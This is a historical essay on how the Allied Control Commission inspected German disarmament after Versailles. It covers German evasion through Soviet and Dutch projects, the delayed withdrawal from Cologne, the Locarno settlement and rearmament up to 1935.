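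This limited what even a perfect inspection could achieve. The inspectors could slow rearmament by destroying specialised tools, and they could check what a factory was making on the day they visited. But Germany could still make weapons because it kept its general-purpose machines and the people who knew how to use them.

### Military work abroad

The inspectors' right of access ended at the German border. The Netherlands and Soviet Russia had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, so they had no duty to admit the inspectors.

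Much of the foreign work may not have been illegal. Burns and Urquidi think that a private German firm could probably make forbidden weapons abroad without breaking the treaty, even with a subsidy from the German military. German officials took the same view. The treaty plainly forbade Germans from importing arms or going abroad for military training, but inspectors in Germany could not observe pilots training in Russia.

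General von Seeckt began looking for a Soviet partnership early. In 1919 he sent Enver Pasha, a former Turkish minister, to Russia, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. The first contract that Burns and Urquidi identify dates from 15 March 1922, when the German army engaged the Junkers company to build aircraft in the Soviet Union. Three other projects covered weapons that Germany could not have at home:

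- At Lipetsk the army ran an airfield from 1924, where about 120 fighter pilots had trained by 1933.
- Kazan was the site for work on tanks.
- Near Samara a factory was set up to produce chlorine, phosgene and other gases, but it closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were not sharing enough information.

The Allies had early hints of German-Soviet contact. In July 1920 the Control Commission asked the German government to stop a Russian train carrying 100 cannon and 10,000 guns, which the Germans had taken from interned Soviet soldiers. According to a French account that Tanner cites, the government deliberately ignored the request and the train left. Still, Tanner thinks the secrecy of the later projects made it impossible for the inspectors to find hard evidence.

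The German navy used the Netherlands to keep up its knowledge of submarines. In 1922 Krupp set up a Dutch front company, the *Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw* ("engineering office for shipbuilding"), and staffed it with its own naval designers from Kiel. The navy subsidised it. Shipyards in Spain and Finland later built prototypes.

Naval inspectors had found a similar case in 1920, when a German firm was making submarine conning towers, the raised structures on top of the hull, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The Germans refused to show them the drawings or to order the firm to stop. The inspectors called this a violation, but the treaty only barred Germany from building or acquiring submarines, and making a conning tower for export was arguably neither.

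The Soviet projects became public in December 1926, when German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them into Germany. The charges were repeated in the German parliament, and the Soviets confirmed them. The Control Commission had by then spent almost seven years in Germany, but the disclosure came from the army's domestic opponents. The Allies still agreed within days to withdraw the inspectors.

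### Secret money and hidden weapons

The foreign work did leave one trace in Germany, which was the money Berlin spent on it. Foch had wanted the treaty to control military spending, but the final terms left this out, so the inspectors could demand documents but had no spending limit to check the accounts against. After 1925 the army budgeted nearly ten million marks for flying units it was not supposed to have, including about two million for Lipetsk. An auditor might have noticed such sums, although the army would presumably have tried to disguise them.

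The inspectors also knew much more about Germany's armed associations than about the help the army gave them. When Polish insurgents and German volunteers fought in Upper Silesia in 1921, Seeckt secretly supplied the Germans with weapons and with officers in civilian clothes. Burns and Urquidi are unsure whether this was normal practice or an emergency measure.

A later and larger case was the "Black Reichswehr", a force of labour troops that served as an illegal army reserve and had between 20,000 and 80,000 members. The authorities officially disbanded it in September 1923, after one of its leaders, Major Buchrucker, tried to use it for a coup. Inspections were suspended that year because of the Ruhr occupation, so the Control Commission was absent when it might have had the most to find.

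The best evidence on hidden weapons comes from the army itself. On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the Control Commission left, General Wilhelm Heye, Seeckt's successor, told the German cabinet what the army was holding illegally. His figures can be set against the treaty's limits:

| Weapon | Treaty limit | Illegal stocks in February 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 102,000 | About 350,000 rifles |
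| Machine guns | 1,926 | 12,000 |
| Field guns, howitzers and heavier guns | 288 | 675 |

These numbers are large for a country that had just been through seven years of inspection, but small compared with what Germany had given up. Tanner quotes a May 1922 newspaper count of 5,855,000 rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns destroyed. If all the hidden weapons dated from the war, the army had kept roughly one rifle in eighteen and one machine gun in ten. Heye did not separate old stock from later production and imports, so some of the weapons may have been newer.

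Heye himself thought the hoard was inadequate. There was ammunition for about one day of battle, and the army had no tanks, pilots or gas weapons.

### How much did the inspectors detect?

Burns and Urquidi conclude that German documents show no significant evasion passing undetected by the Control Commission between 1923 and 1927, although many details stayed hidden. They reach a similar verdict on 1920–1922. I think they are right about the kinds of violation, but they overstate how much the inspectors knew about the amounts, even if we set aside the work abroad. The inspectors knew that Germany had not surrendered all its surplus weapons, but not that it was hiding more than three times its permitted number of rifles. They could hardly have worked this out, because they never obtained reliable figures for what Germany had held in 1918.

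The verdict on the early years also fits poorly with another passage in the same study, which lists four kinds of secret activity that the inspectors had not uncovered at the time: the Soviet collaboration, army support for illegal groups, economic preparations for war, and the survival of the General Staff. The verdict could be defended on the grounds that the Soviet collaboration was still mostly administrative in 1922 and that the inspectors identified the General Staff soon afterwards, but that defence depends heavily on what counts as "significant".

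Burns and Urquidi acknowledge that the inspectors may look successful either because they found nearly everything or because people who violate treaties avoid leaving documents for historians. Captured files can confirm that a violation took place, but they are much weaker evidence that there were no others.

Other accounts have limits too. Shuster based *German Disarmament after World War I* on British and French documents, which are better evidence of what the inspectors knew than of what deceived them. Tanner relies heavily on Michael Salewski's 1966 German history of the inspections and gives more weight than Burns and Urquidi to what secrecy hid from the Allies. Repington believed in 1925 that the inspectors had revealed only a small part of the violations. This was a guess, because he had no access to the German files, but Heye's figures make it more plausible.

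Morgan instead claimed that the Allies withdrew the Control Commission, despite knowing of violations, in exchange for the 1925 Locarno agreements on western Europe's borders. If he was right, failure to detect violations was not the main problem.

Analysts judging an evasion must also decide how far back to look. Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, divided German rearmament between the wars into three phases with different aims and methods. The CIA's *Long Term Deception* calls his research definitive but warns intelligence analysts against treating the phases separately. In its example, a British analyst assessing German air power in 1938 would have been unwise to look back only to when Hitler took power.

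That is a good reason to take the foreign projects more seriously than their size in the 1920s suggests. Germany had no submarines when the inspectors left and built none until 1935, but by then it had a tested design. The small boats built in Finland from drawings made in the Netherlands were the prototypes for U-1 to U-24.

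## How did the findings delay the withdrawal from Cologne, and did the delay bring compliance?

The Allies kept troops in the Cologne zone for just over a year after 10 January 1925, when they were due to leave. During the delay, and probably partly because of it, Germany began scrapping gunmaking machinery that the Allies had wanted gone for years. Disputes over its General Staff, police and armed associations were still unresolved when the troops left. The decision to leave owed more to the Locarno treaties, a security settlement that Germany and its western neighbours reached in October 1925, than to German compliance.

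### The decision to stay

The general inspection was still running when the Allies had to decide whether to withdraw from Cologne. On 18 December 1924 Lord Curzon, speaking for the British government, told the House of Lords that the Control Commission could not report by the deadline of 10 January. He blamed "constant and persistent obstruction" by Germany over the previous two years (Hansard, 1924). But the Ruhr occupation had also stopped inspection for much of that time, and the general inspection had begun only four months before the deadline.

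By 28 December the Conference of Ambassadors had decided unanimously not to evacuate. The *Nelson Evening Mail* gave two reasons: the Allies were still waiting for the report, and they already had evidence that Germany had not carried out the disarmament clauses. Despite the unanimous decision, Britain and France had different aims. *Germany's Hidden Arms*, a press cable from London, reported the view of the *Observer*'s diplomatic correspondent that Britain genuinely wanted to leave, while France wanted to stay as long as possible and so needed only to show that Germany had defaulted, "whether the defaults are serious or not".

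The Allies delivered their note in Berlin on 5 January 1925. *Allied Note*, a cable in New Zealand's *Manawatu Standard*, lists six charges and the treaty articles behind them:

- Germany had re-formed the General Staff under another guise (Article 160).
- The army was recruiting and training short-term volunteers (Article 174).
- The conversion of arms factories was far from complete (Article 168).
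- Germany still held surplus war material of all kinds (Articles 164 and 169).
- It had not begun to reorganise the state police (Article 162).
- It had not passed all the laws and regulations that the Allies demanded in September 1922 (Article 211).

Burns and Urquidi point out that the charges about the General Staff and the volunteers were not among the five demands of 1922. Since the general inspection was supposed to cover only those five, Germany had some reason to feel that the Allies had added to the list. But the 1924 agreement concerned only the inspection, and the evacuation depended on Germany carrying out the whole treaty.

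### Why delay was easy to use

Each earlier penalty had required a government to order troops forward, and Britain had refused to do so over Frankfurt in 1920 and the Ruhr in 1923. In January 1925 Britain took part in a penalty it would have liked to end, because this only meant keeping the garrison in Cologne.

Curzon told the Lords that Britain could not withdraw on its own, because the treaty made evacuation a matter for all the Allies. Disagreement among the Allies had often spared Germany a new occupation, but disagreement about whether Germany had earned the evacuation kept the troops in place. The Cologne delay was therefore a penalty by default, a sanction that stays in place unless the parties agree to lift it.

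Delaying the withdrawal was also fairly cheap for the Allies. According to the U.S. State Department's notes to the treaty, a special account under the Dawes Plan, funded by Germany's reparations payments, covered the costs of the occupation.

The German government called the delay a reprisal, which the Allies formally denied. On 5 March 1925, Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that the treaty's basic term of occupation was fifteen years, with early withdrawal as an "alleviation" that Germany could earn by good conduct. Hansard (1925) records an interruption from Ramsay MacDonald, by then out of office: "Shortening? Is it not extension?"

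The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. If the Allies were staying as a punishment, they had to show that Germany's violations were serious enough to justify it, but if withdrawal was a reward, Germany had to show that it had complied. The treaty's wording favours Chamberlain's view that withdrawal was a reward, because it made each stage conditional on faithful execution. But according to Burns and Urquidi, Germans widely assumed in 1924 that the troops would leave on schedule once Germany had accepted the Dawes Plan and the general inspection. The distinction must have meant little to the inhabitants of the zone, who numbered about two million according to one Berlin newspaper.

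### Five months without particulars

The Allies imposed the penalty before they had finished preparing their case.

The German government protested at once. According to *Occupied Germany*, a cable in the *Otago Daily Times*, it asked for details as soon as possible. It accepted that the Allies could postpone the evacuation over German shortcomings, but only if these were in proportion to the hardship of a longer occupation. It also insisted that Germany had disarmed so thoroughly that it no longer counted militarily in Europe.

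Burns and Urquidi think the request for details was fair, and it is hard to disagree, since Germany couldn't convert "numerous factories" without knowing which ones. But it could have acted on the older complaints without waiting, because the Allies had been pressing it about the police and the factories for years. In late January the Allies promised a list as soon as possible and said the occupation would continue in the meantime.

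The Control Commission's full report ran to 162 pages. One speaker in the Commons debate of 5 March, recorded in Hansard, had heard that the report reached the ambassadors only on 3 March, more than seven weeks after the evacuation date. Chamberlain admitted in the same debate that the government still had no "considered appreciation of the points in which Germany is in default", but maintained that it had known enough in January to say that Germany was in default.

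Chamberlain was reluctant to publish the report because it listed every default without separating the important ones from the minor ones. Curzon took the same position in the Lords. The Spectator (1925) reported his promise to publish the material facts but not the whole document, and called his answer satisfactory "so far as it went". Marshal Foch's committee then spent March and early April grading the defaults. It reported on 10 April to the ambassadors, who needed almost two more months to agree on a note.

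### The British and French tests

The ambassadors were slow partly because Britain and France had different tests for leaving.

Chamberlain wanted Germany to carry out the "substantial and necessary measures of disarmament". He called the security of Europe overwhelmingly important, but said that only the treaty's terms could justify the occupation. According to Hansard, Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, told the Commons on 19 March that the evacuation had no connection with French security.

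The French government thought it did. France wanted to keep control of the Rhine area until Germany had fulfilled the treaty's terms "in their widest metaphysical sense", in the words of a commentator quoted by Burns and Urquidi. That meant Germany had to show that it was both unable and unwilling to attack France.

Germany could pass the British test by scrapping machines and changing regulations, and inspectors could check that it had. It could not pass the French test this way, because inspectors might report that its army was too weak to invade, but they could not learn from visiting barracks what a German government would want to do in ten years.

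Germany had meanwhile proposed a security pact for the Rhine in a memorandum of 9 February, and members of Parliament suspected that the Allies were holding Cologne to bargain with. Captain Wedgwood Benn asked Chamberlain about this on 8 April, and Chamberlain replied "No, Sir." According to Hansard, Benn answered that the long failure to publish the reasons for the delay lent "considerable colour" to the suspicion. He had a point, since withholding the reasons made them harder to believe. Benn asked again on 29 April and received the same denial.

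Gustav Stresemann, now the German foreign minister, went further in a speech to the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 18 May. According to a summary by the U.S. Naval Institute that summer, he said the dispute was about whether the Allies could go on denying respect and equality to a nation of sixty million, not about any particular clause of the treaty.

### The June note

Germany finally received the particulars in early June, in a note that British ministers dated to 4 June and Burns and Urquidi date to 5 June. *German Disarmament*, a cable from Paris, described the note as conciliatory and five pages long, with two annexes. In one annex, the Reparation Commission confirmed that Germany was up to date with its reparations payments, so only the military defaults stood in the way of evacuation.

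The Allies argued that the defaults mattered most in combination, because together, if not quickly remedied, they would let Germany rebuild an army based on the idea of a nation in arms. They offered to order the evacuation of the Cologne zone once Germany had corrected the defaults listed in the third part of the annexed memorandum, and said that nothing would then prevent the withdrawal of the Control Commission.

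Burns and Urquidi count thirteen violations with several dozen specific charges. *Die Angst vor der Reichswehr* (1925) ("The Fear of the German Army"), an article in a newspaper from Halle, summarises the demands:

- Germany had to cut the police from 180,000 men to 150,000, give them the status of civil servants for life, and hand in the steel helmets of the uniformed state police.
- Krupp had to destroy the large machine in its workshop No. 10 and eleven presses for making compressed explosives.
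- The state-owned Deutsche Werke had to demolish a furnace and a steelworks building at Spandau, and reduce the rolling mill there.
- General von Seeckt, as chief of the army command, had to give up the powers of a commander-in-chief and go back to being the defence minister's chief of staff. Several offices that the Control Commission regarded as parts of the General Staff had to close.
- The army had to stop taking short-term volunteers and keep early discharges within the treaty's limit.
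- A long list of associations had to stay out of military matters and break off contact with the defence ministry.

Chamberlain had said in March that the Allies needed to separate the important defaults from the trivial ones, and they had only partly done so. They demanded that Germany dismantle the General Staff, but they also complained that it had allowed itself almost twice the approved number of blank cartridges and too many carts for its trench mortars.

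The Halle newspaper also disputed the Allied figures for the weapons Germany had already surrendered. The Allies counted about 33,000 gun and howitzer barrels and 88,000 machine guns, while German official statistics listed 54,887 and 105,000. After five years of inspection, the two sides still did not agree even on how many weapons Germany had handed over.

The Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Entwaffnungsnote* ("The Disarmament Note") called the gap between the listed offences and the sanction almost ridiculous. That was true for some of the offences, but the objection is weaker against the charges about the army command and the volunteers, which concerned Germany's ability to expand its army quickly.

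British officials told the Halle newspaper's correspondent that the demands were a minimum and not negotiable, although the Allies would correct technical details and mistakes. According to Hansard, a minister still told the Commons on 28 July that the troops would leave as soon as Germany had completed the measures in the note, but the Allies abandoned that position less than four months later.

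### What Germany and the Allies agreed at Locarno

Negotiations on the pact continued through the summer. France withdrew its last troops from the Ruhr by the end of August. In October ministers met at Locarno, where they initialled the main treaty on the 16th, and it was signed in London on 1 December. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*.

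In Article 1 the five countries guaranteed the demilitarised zone and Germany's borders with France and Belgium. In Article 2 Germany and France, and Germany and Belgium, promised not to attack each other. The main exceptions were action through the League of Nations and self-defence. Self-defence included resisting a "flagrant breach" of the zone if armed forces assembling there made immediate action necessary.

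Under Article 4, a country that alleged a breach normally had to take it to the Council of the League. If the Council agreed, the other signatories had to give the victim military help. In a flagrant case they had to help without waiting for the Council, but only once each had satisfied itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. Britain or Italy could therefore decide that a particular German move did not qualify.

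In Article 3 of the Locarno Pact, Germany agreed with France and Belgium to settle their disputes peacefully. Judges would decide disputes over legal rights, and other disputes would go to a conciliation commission and then to the League Council.

In July a member of the House of Lords had asked whether arbitration under the pact would cover disputes about German factories and police, or about the dates for evacuating the other two zones. Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (1925) records his complaint that the draft was too obscure to tell. Article 6 of the final treaty left rights and obligations under the Treaty of Versailles unchanged, so the Allies probably kept those decisions for themselves.

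Germany gave no similar guarantee of its eastern borders. *What's the context* (2015), by British government historians, explains that Germany signed arbitration treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and that France signed treaties of mutual assistance with both countries to make up for the missing guarantee. According to *Locarno 1925*, a Foreign Office history, the negotiators redrafted the main pact so that France could act against Germany if the League decided to respond to a German attack on Poland or Czechoslovakia.

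The treaty set up no inspection body. The League Council ruled on 11 December 1925 that its right to investigate German disarmament extended to the demilitarised zone, but it had no permanent staff of officers there. The lack of inspectors mattered less for troops in the zone than it would have for hidden rifles, because France would almost certainly have noticed an army marching to the Rhine. Germany told the other signatories when it sent troops into the zone in 1936.

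### From the October reply to the evacuation

Germany answered the June note on 23 October, a week after the ministers had initialled the treaty. It sorted the Allied demands into four lists:

1. demands it had fulfilled
2. demands it would fulfil by 15 November
3. demands whose execution it could assure by 15 November
4. demands that raised "special difficulties"

The Allies accepted the German claims in the first three lists, and so took some promises on trust. On 6 November the ambassadors asked for more information on certain points. The Manawatu Standard's *Note to Germany* (1925) reported that the ambassadors might set 1 December as the evacuation date if the reply was satisfactory.

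According to Time's *Germany*, Germany then also promised to curtail Seeckt's authority, demilitarise the police and replace their green uniforms, and suppress military training in athletic societies. Foch's committee reported in November that Germany was making "genuine efforts" to disarm. Only the General Staff, the strength of the security police, and the secret military associations remained unresolved. Germany's latest promises covered almost exactly these subjects, so the Allies had assurances on the hardest questions but had not yet settled them.

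Between 14 and 16 November the Conference of Ambassadors decided to evacuate Cologne even if Germany had not fully resolved those points. That week the British government published papers including a list of the outstanding demands, according to Chamberlain's written answer in Hansard.

The Reichstag approved the Locarno treaties on 27 November. The first British detachment left Cologne on 30 November, the last Belgian and French troops left on 30 January 1926, and the evacuation officially ended at midnight the next day.

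### What Germany did, and what it left undone

Burns and Urquidi mention two main practical steps during 1925. In July Germany appointed a commission under General von Pawelsz to work with the Control Commission, and on 20 October Krupp "at long last" began to demolish its large gunmaking plants. Germany must also have met some smaller demands over the summer, since in October it listed them as fulfilled.

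The table compares the main demands with the position when the Allies decided to leave and with the complaints they made the following year.

| Subject | Position in November 1925 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms factories | Krupp demolition under way | No renewed complaint in Burns and Urquidi's account of 1926 |
| Surplus weapons | No longer among the open points | The army reported about 350,000 illegal rifles in February 1927 |
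| Short-term volunteers | No longer among the open points | The Allies were complaining again by October 1926 |
| General Staff | Germany promised to curtail Seeckt's authority, but the dispute stayed open | Complaints throughout 1926 |
| Police | Germany promised demilitarisation and new uniforms, but the numbers stayed in dispute | Complaints until a settlement in December 1926 |
| Armed associations | Germany promised to suppress military training, but the dispute stayed open | Complaints until a settlement in December 1926 |

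The most lasting result was in the factories, because a demolished gun plant would stay out of use and inspectors could confirm the demolition by visiting the site. The ban on short-term volunteers depended on the army's continued obedience, and within a year the Allies had evidence that the army was breaking it.

By November 1925 the Allies were apparently satisfied about surplus weapons, although the German army was probably already hiding most of the rifles it reported in 1927. Counting the demands that the Allies regarded as settled would therefore overstate how far Germany had complied.

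### Pressure, bargain or a lower demand?

The first evidence that the delay pressured Germany to comply is the June note. After years of more general complaints, the Allies named specific machines and offered to evacuate Cologne in return for compliance. By the end of October, Krupp was demolishing its plants. Germany also asked for the immediate evacuation of Cologne in the same note as its November concessions, so the government clearly had the reward in mind.

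The timing is less convincing evidence that the delay brought compliance. The Allies had hoped that Germany would finish by September. Apart from the Pawelsz commission, the clearest signs of action came only after the ministers had initialled the Locarno treaty. Krupp started work four days later, and the German reply followed three days after that. The continued occupation alone does not easily explain why so much happened in one week in October, nine months into the delay. Part of the lag is probably because Germany did not know the detailed demands until June and then needed time to plan the demolition of a large works.

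The Locarno treaties explain the timing better, and both governments had domestic reasons to link the two issues. According to Time, German Nationalists taunted Stresemann for having "swallowed" Allied promises about the Rhineland that they said the Allies would never keep. The promise to leave Cologne improved the treaties' chances in the Reichstag, which was about to meet. The Nationalists had left the government by the time of the vote, and Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *November 1925* credits the opposition Social Democrats with supplying the votes needed for a majority. The State Department's notes also connect the evacuation with the political change that brought Germany into the League.

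In the spring, British ministers denied that they were keeping troops in Cologne to gain a pact. Even if that was true, they could still have decided in the autumn to leave early to save one.

The Allies also lowered their demand. In June British officials had called the list of required measures a minimum, and in July the government wanted the measures completed. In November the Allies settled for good progress and promises, although some of the most serious charges, about the General Staff, the police numbers and the secret associations, were still unresolved.

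Britain did not have to change its position much. Chamberlain had spoken since March of substantial measures, and even officers as sceptical as those on Foch's committee now vouched for German efforts. France's position changed more, most likely because of Locarno, where Britain and Italy promised in October to help France against a German attack. After that, Germany's few thousand extra policemen were a less pressing reason for the Allies to stay in Cologne.

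The three explanations fit together fairly well. The delay gave Germany a reason to deal with specific, checkable demands, most clearly at Krupp. Locarno made both sides want a quick settlement, and the Allies got one by leaving the hardest demands unresolved. The delay may also have helped produce Locarno, since Germany proposed the pact five weeks after the January note. But Germany also had other reasons to want better relations with the West.

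The Allies could use delayed withdrawal as a penalty only once for each zone, because their right to reoccupy evacuated land applied to unpaid reparations, not to disarmament. After the last troops left Cologne, the next scheduled withdrawal the Allies could refuse was from Coblenz, in January 1930.

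## What happened after the inspectors and the troops had left?

German rearmament did not noticeably speed up when the Control Commission left in January 1927. It grew a little after the last Allied troops went home in 1930, and a great deal from 1934, the year after Hitler took power. Britain and France knew about most of this without inspectors, but they could not agree on what to do.

### How the Control Commission ended

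In February 1926, two weeks after the evacuation of Cologne, Austen Chamberlain told the Commons that the Control Commission would leave once it had brought its task to a satisfactory conclusion (Hansard, 1926). The task then grew. The Allies were still complaining about the General Staff, the police and the armed associations when they discovered that Germany was modernising fortresses near its eastern border, at Königsberg, Glogau, Lötzen and Küstrin. By October, according to Burns and Urquidi, the Allies were again objecting to short-term enlistments and arms exports.

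Germany had joined the League of Nations in September, and the British were impatient to end inspection. In November they proposed a "minimum program" of remaining demands. By 9 December the Conference of Ambassadors had agreed with Germany on everything except the fortresses and a law on arms exports. Two days later the governments announced that the Control Commission would leave on 31 January 1927. They kept to that date although the fortress dispute was still unsettled.

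Marshal Foch then declared that Germany had fully complied. TIME's *Momentous Transition* called this untrue, and explained that the Allies had accepted a "practical minimum" of German armament that left France safe. The Reichstag passed the export law in May, and the American military attaché in Berlin concluded that Germany had met all the Allied demands. But on 28 July, six months after the inspectors had left, the British government told Parliament that Germany had still not fully satisfied some points of the agreement, and that nobody could call its disarmament complete until it did (Hansard, 1927).

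### An inspection power nobody used

The Allies kept the right to inspect. Under Article 213, Germany had to give "every facility" for any investigation the League Council considered necessary. The Council could decide by majority vote, so Germany alone could not block an investigation, even after it gained a seat there.

The League had prepared for the inspectors' departure. It adopted a scheme for investigations on 27 September 1924, according to the notes in *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, from the Office of the Historian at the U.S. State Department. By March 1925 it had named generals to preside over commissions of investigation for the four defeated countries (Hansard, 1925). But these commissions would travel only if the Council sent them, and TIME expected the Council to do so only after a member state protested. The Council never ordered an investigation in Germany.

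France had wanted something stronger, and from 1924 its delegates pressed the League for a permanent system of control in the Rhineland that would outlast the occupation. In December 1926 the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Allies and Germany* relayed a Paris newspaper's report that Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, wanted the five Locarno powers to run it. Germany was one of the five, so it would have helped inspect its own territory. The German government still objected vigorously, and the British also protested. Briand gave way to save the rest of the settlement.

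A permanent staff could have made routine visits, but under Article 213 a government that wanted a visit first had to accuse Germany in front of the Council. Requesting an inspection therefore meant starting a diplomatic dispute.

### The fortress bargain of 1927

Article 180 let Germany keep the fortifications on its southern and eastern borders "in their existing state". The German government took this to mean their existing effectiveness. It argued that, since guns had improved and concrete had aged, Germany could modernise the forts to keep them as useful as before. The Allies at first wanted all the new construction destroyed, then accepted some of it. They demanded the demolition of 88 projects, and Germany offered 20. The two sides settled on 28 demolitions on 1 February 1927, the day after the Control Commission dissolved.

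The Allies proposed sending inspection teams to check the demolitions, but the German government rejected them as the Control Commission under another name. It agreed instead to visits by individual technical experts from the Allied powers. They visited in early 1927 and by the middle of the year had confirmed that Germany had completed all 28 demolitions.

This was among the most successful checks of the period, and it took place after the inspectorate had gone. It helped that the job was limited. The experts had an agreed list of structures, each either standing or not, and would go home when they had finished. But the list covered less than a third of what the Allies had first demanded, and the agreement did not stop construction. In his report on 1931, the British military attaché in Berlin wrote that Germany was still reconstructing its eastern fortifications, partly in probable breach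 of Article 180.

### Watching Germany from outside

After the inspectors left, the Allies relied on military attachés, secret sources, travellers and the German press. Foch's committee in Paris continued to record violations, many of them small. In April 1928 it complained that soldiers had been entering the demilitarised zone for patriotic ceremonies. Its examples included a general and two officers from the defence ministry who had attended a ski championship in the Black Forest. They were unarmed, but Foch considered their presence "at least a technical violation" of Article 43.

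Burns and Urquidi describe how the committee found some of its other cases:

- A newspaper article mentioned seaplanes at the German naval manoeuvres of September 1928.
- A trade catalogue showed that the aircraft maker Rohrbach was openly selling military planes, to be built at its Copenhagen branch.
- A long investigation produced the names and ranks of dozens of German officers serving in South American armies.

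The British representative at the Conference of Ambassadors refused to sign protests about such things. He argued that the League was now responsible for supervising German disarmament, so the Conference had no jurisdiction. This suited Britain, which did not want a dispute, but it was legally doubtful, because in July 1927 the British government had told Parliament that the League had taken over the clauses Germany had *fully* carried out. Germany had not yet met some of its other obligations, such as a December 1926 agreement to dispose of about 1,600 police barracks, training grounds and ranges, and the committee was still complaining about these in 1930. The Conference, badly split over its own powers, ended in 1931.

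Two British military reports are better evidence of what outsiders could find out. In a January 1930 review of the German situation, General Milne, the head of the British army, noted that the defence ministry's telephone directory had a section called "Generalstab" (General Staff), with a chief and four departments, which did not appear in the official army list. He also reported that the army was practising with dummy tanks and guns, and that foreign firms were designing weapons for it. The British attaché in Berlin estimated that the army had trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limits in 1929. That was far fewer than the Control Commission's 1924 estimate of early discharges, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

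Milne did not think the German army was a danger to the peace of Europe. He thought its leaders were preparing for a large expansion later, if politics allowed one.

Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the attaché in Berlin, reached a similar conclusion about 1931, but with more unease. He described an anti-tank gun that the army had disguised as a wooden dummy. Only the barrel and a few other parts were wood, while the carriage, shield and sights were real. If the army was secretly storing real barrels, it could arm every unit in a few hours. Little new equipment had reached the troops so far, but violations were becoming more frequent and less concealed, and he wondered whether they were "the thin end of the wedge".

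Burns and Urquidi tentatively conclude from evidence like this that ordinary intelligence was as effective as the Control Commission. That seems right for training, organisation and new weapons, which attachés could watch at manoeuvres, but it is less convincing for factories. Milne had information on illegal production at eight plants but admitted that he knew little about arms manufacture inside Germany, which inspectors with a right of entry could check.

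### Did rearmament speed up after 1927?

The historian Berenice Carroll found no significant increase in the general level of German rearmament after the Control Commission left. She used the German army's mobilisation plans and its Ordnance Office's reports on whether those plans were feasible.

The army's war plans barely changed. From 1925 to 1932 it aimed to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men. The Ordnance Office thought this unrealistic because the army had too few weapons, so the army concentrated on an emergency force of 16 divisions. A secret survey in 1928 found only three unauthorised firms making rifles, machine guns, artillery or ammunition. Even including the authorised factories, actual and planned cartridge output came to well under half of the 250 million a month the army wanted.

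By 1931 the German army had ten tanks, six medium and four light. It had 29 reconnaissance planes, 15 fighters and 26 night bombers. It was issuing anti-tank guns to some units, but expected to need another seven years to give each regiment six.

Ammunition may be an exception. General Heye reported in 1927 that the army had enough for one day of battle, and in March 1933 the army command reported enough for fourteen days of war with Poland. The estimates may rest on different assumptions about the fighting, but the gap is large enough to suggest that stocks had grown.

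Carroll's finding is good evidence that ending inspection in 1927 did little harm, but weaker evidence about inspection in general, because the Control Commission that the Allies withdrew that year had hardly been inspecting. Burns and Urquidi describe its work after the general inspection ended in January 1925 as more clerical than supervisory. Germany also faced other restraints after 1927. Allied troops were still in the Rhineland, and after 1929 the depression left the army competing for a shrinking budget.

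### After the last troops left

In August 1929, at a conference in The Hague mainly about reparations, the Allies agreed to evacuate the rest of the Rhineland early. The British left by the end of the year and the French by 30 June 1930. The dispute over the police barracks was still unresolved, but this time the Allies did not make withdrawal conditional on disarmament.

Some forbidden work increased around the time the French left. In 1930 the German government decided to disregard the ban on military aircraft and began storing them secretly. German firms resumed making tanks and aircraft in 1931, in small numbers. The government may have felt safer once the French had gone, but the army had already commissioned tank prototypes from Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall in 1928, so production would probably have started at about this time anyway. Burns and Urquidi cite no document linking the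 aircraft decision to the evacuation. The army stayed at around 100,000 men.

The evacuation probably mattered more for how the Allies could respond to violations. They no longer occupied any zone, so they could not respond by delaying a withdrawal, and a new occupation would have meant sending troops across the border.

### Hitler and the size of the army

Before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the army was planning to add about 20 men to each infantry company, which would have brought the whole army to 102,500. Late that year Hitler decided on a peacetime army of 300,000 men in 21 divisions, a size the army had long planned for wartime.

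Burns and Urquidi reproduce estimates by two historians, Mueller-Hillebrand and Castellan, of how quickly the army grew:

| Date | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–1932 | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| October–November 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
| October–November 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

The two estimates differ on how much the army grew in 1933, but both show it more than doubling between April 1933 and late 1934. No comparable growth followed the departure of the inspectors or the troops. Hitler's government was clearly the main cause, although it built on plans, prototypes and trained pilots inherited from the republic. Shortages of weapons and equipment slowed the expansion, and the army took about eighteen months to reach its target.

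### The French dossier

The French followed this fairly closely. In October 1933 their general staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, which is between the two later estimates. The French government had already compiled a dossier of German violations that summer and sent it to the British Foreign Office for comment on 4 August.

The British did not reply. The French ambassador asked again on 15 September, and a week later Édouard Daladier, the French premier, raised the matter in person with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary. In November Simon told his own ambassador in Paris that examining the dossier might embarrass the disarmament conference, which was still under way in Geneva even though Germany had walked out in October. The ambassador objected that the War Office agreed with 90 per cent of the French evidence and that the French only wanted it checked.

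In December Simon gave the French another reason, which was that Britain's information came mostly from secret sources and so could not be used to prove a charge before the League. France began preparing a case on its own. On 22 January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that this would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and the French apparently dropped the case.

Burns and Urquidi take Simon's second reason seriously. Unlike attachés and spies, an inspectorate could have produced official evidence for governments to use in public. This was probably the Allies' most important loss in 1927, but it probably did not decide the matter in 1933. That November a French deputy named Mandel read out a long list of German violations in parliament, apparently without access to official files, and the French general staff confirmed most of it. The League Council could also have ordered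 an investigation under Article 213 to get the missing proof. Britain opposed bringing the case to the League because it still hoped for a disarmament treaty that would make some German rearmament legal. Three months later the Foreign Office admitted in a memorandum that it had been inclined to take the violations for granted.

### The Saar and the announcements of 1935

Hitler still had one reason to be careful. The German government feared that an open violation might prompt France to occupy the Saar, a coal-mining district on the French border that the League had governed since 1920. The Saar's people were due to vote on their future in January 1935. They voted to rejoin Germany, which took over the district on 1 March.

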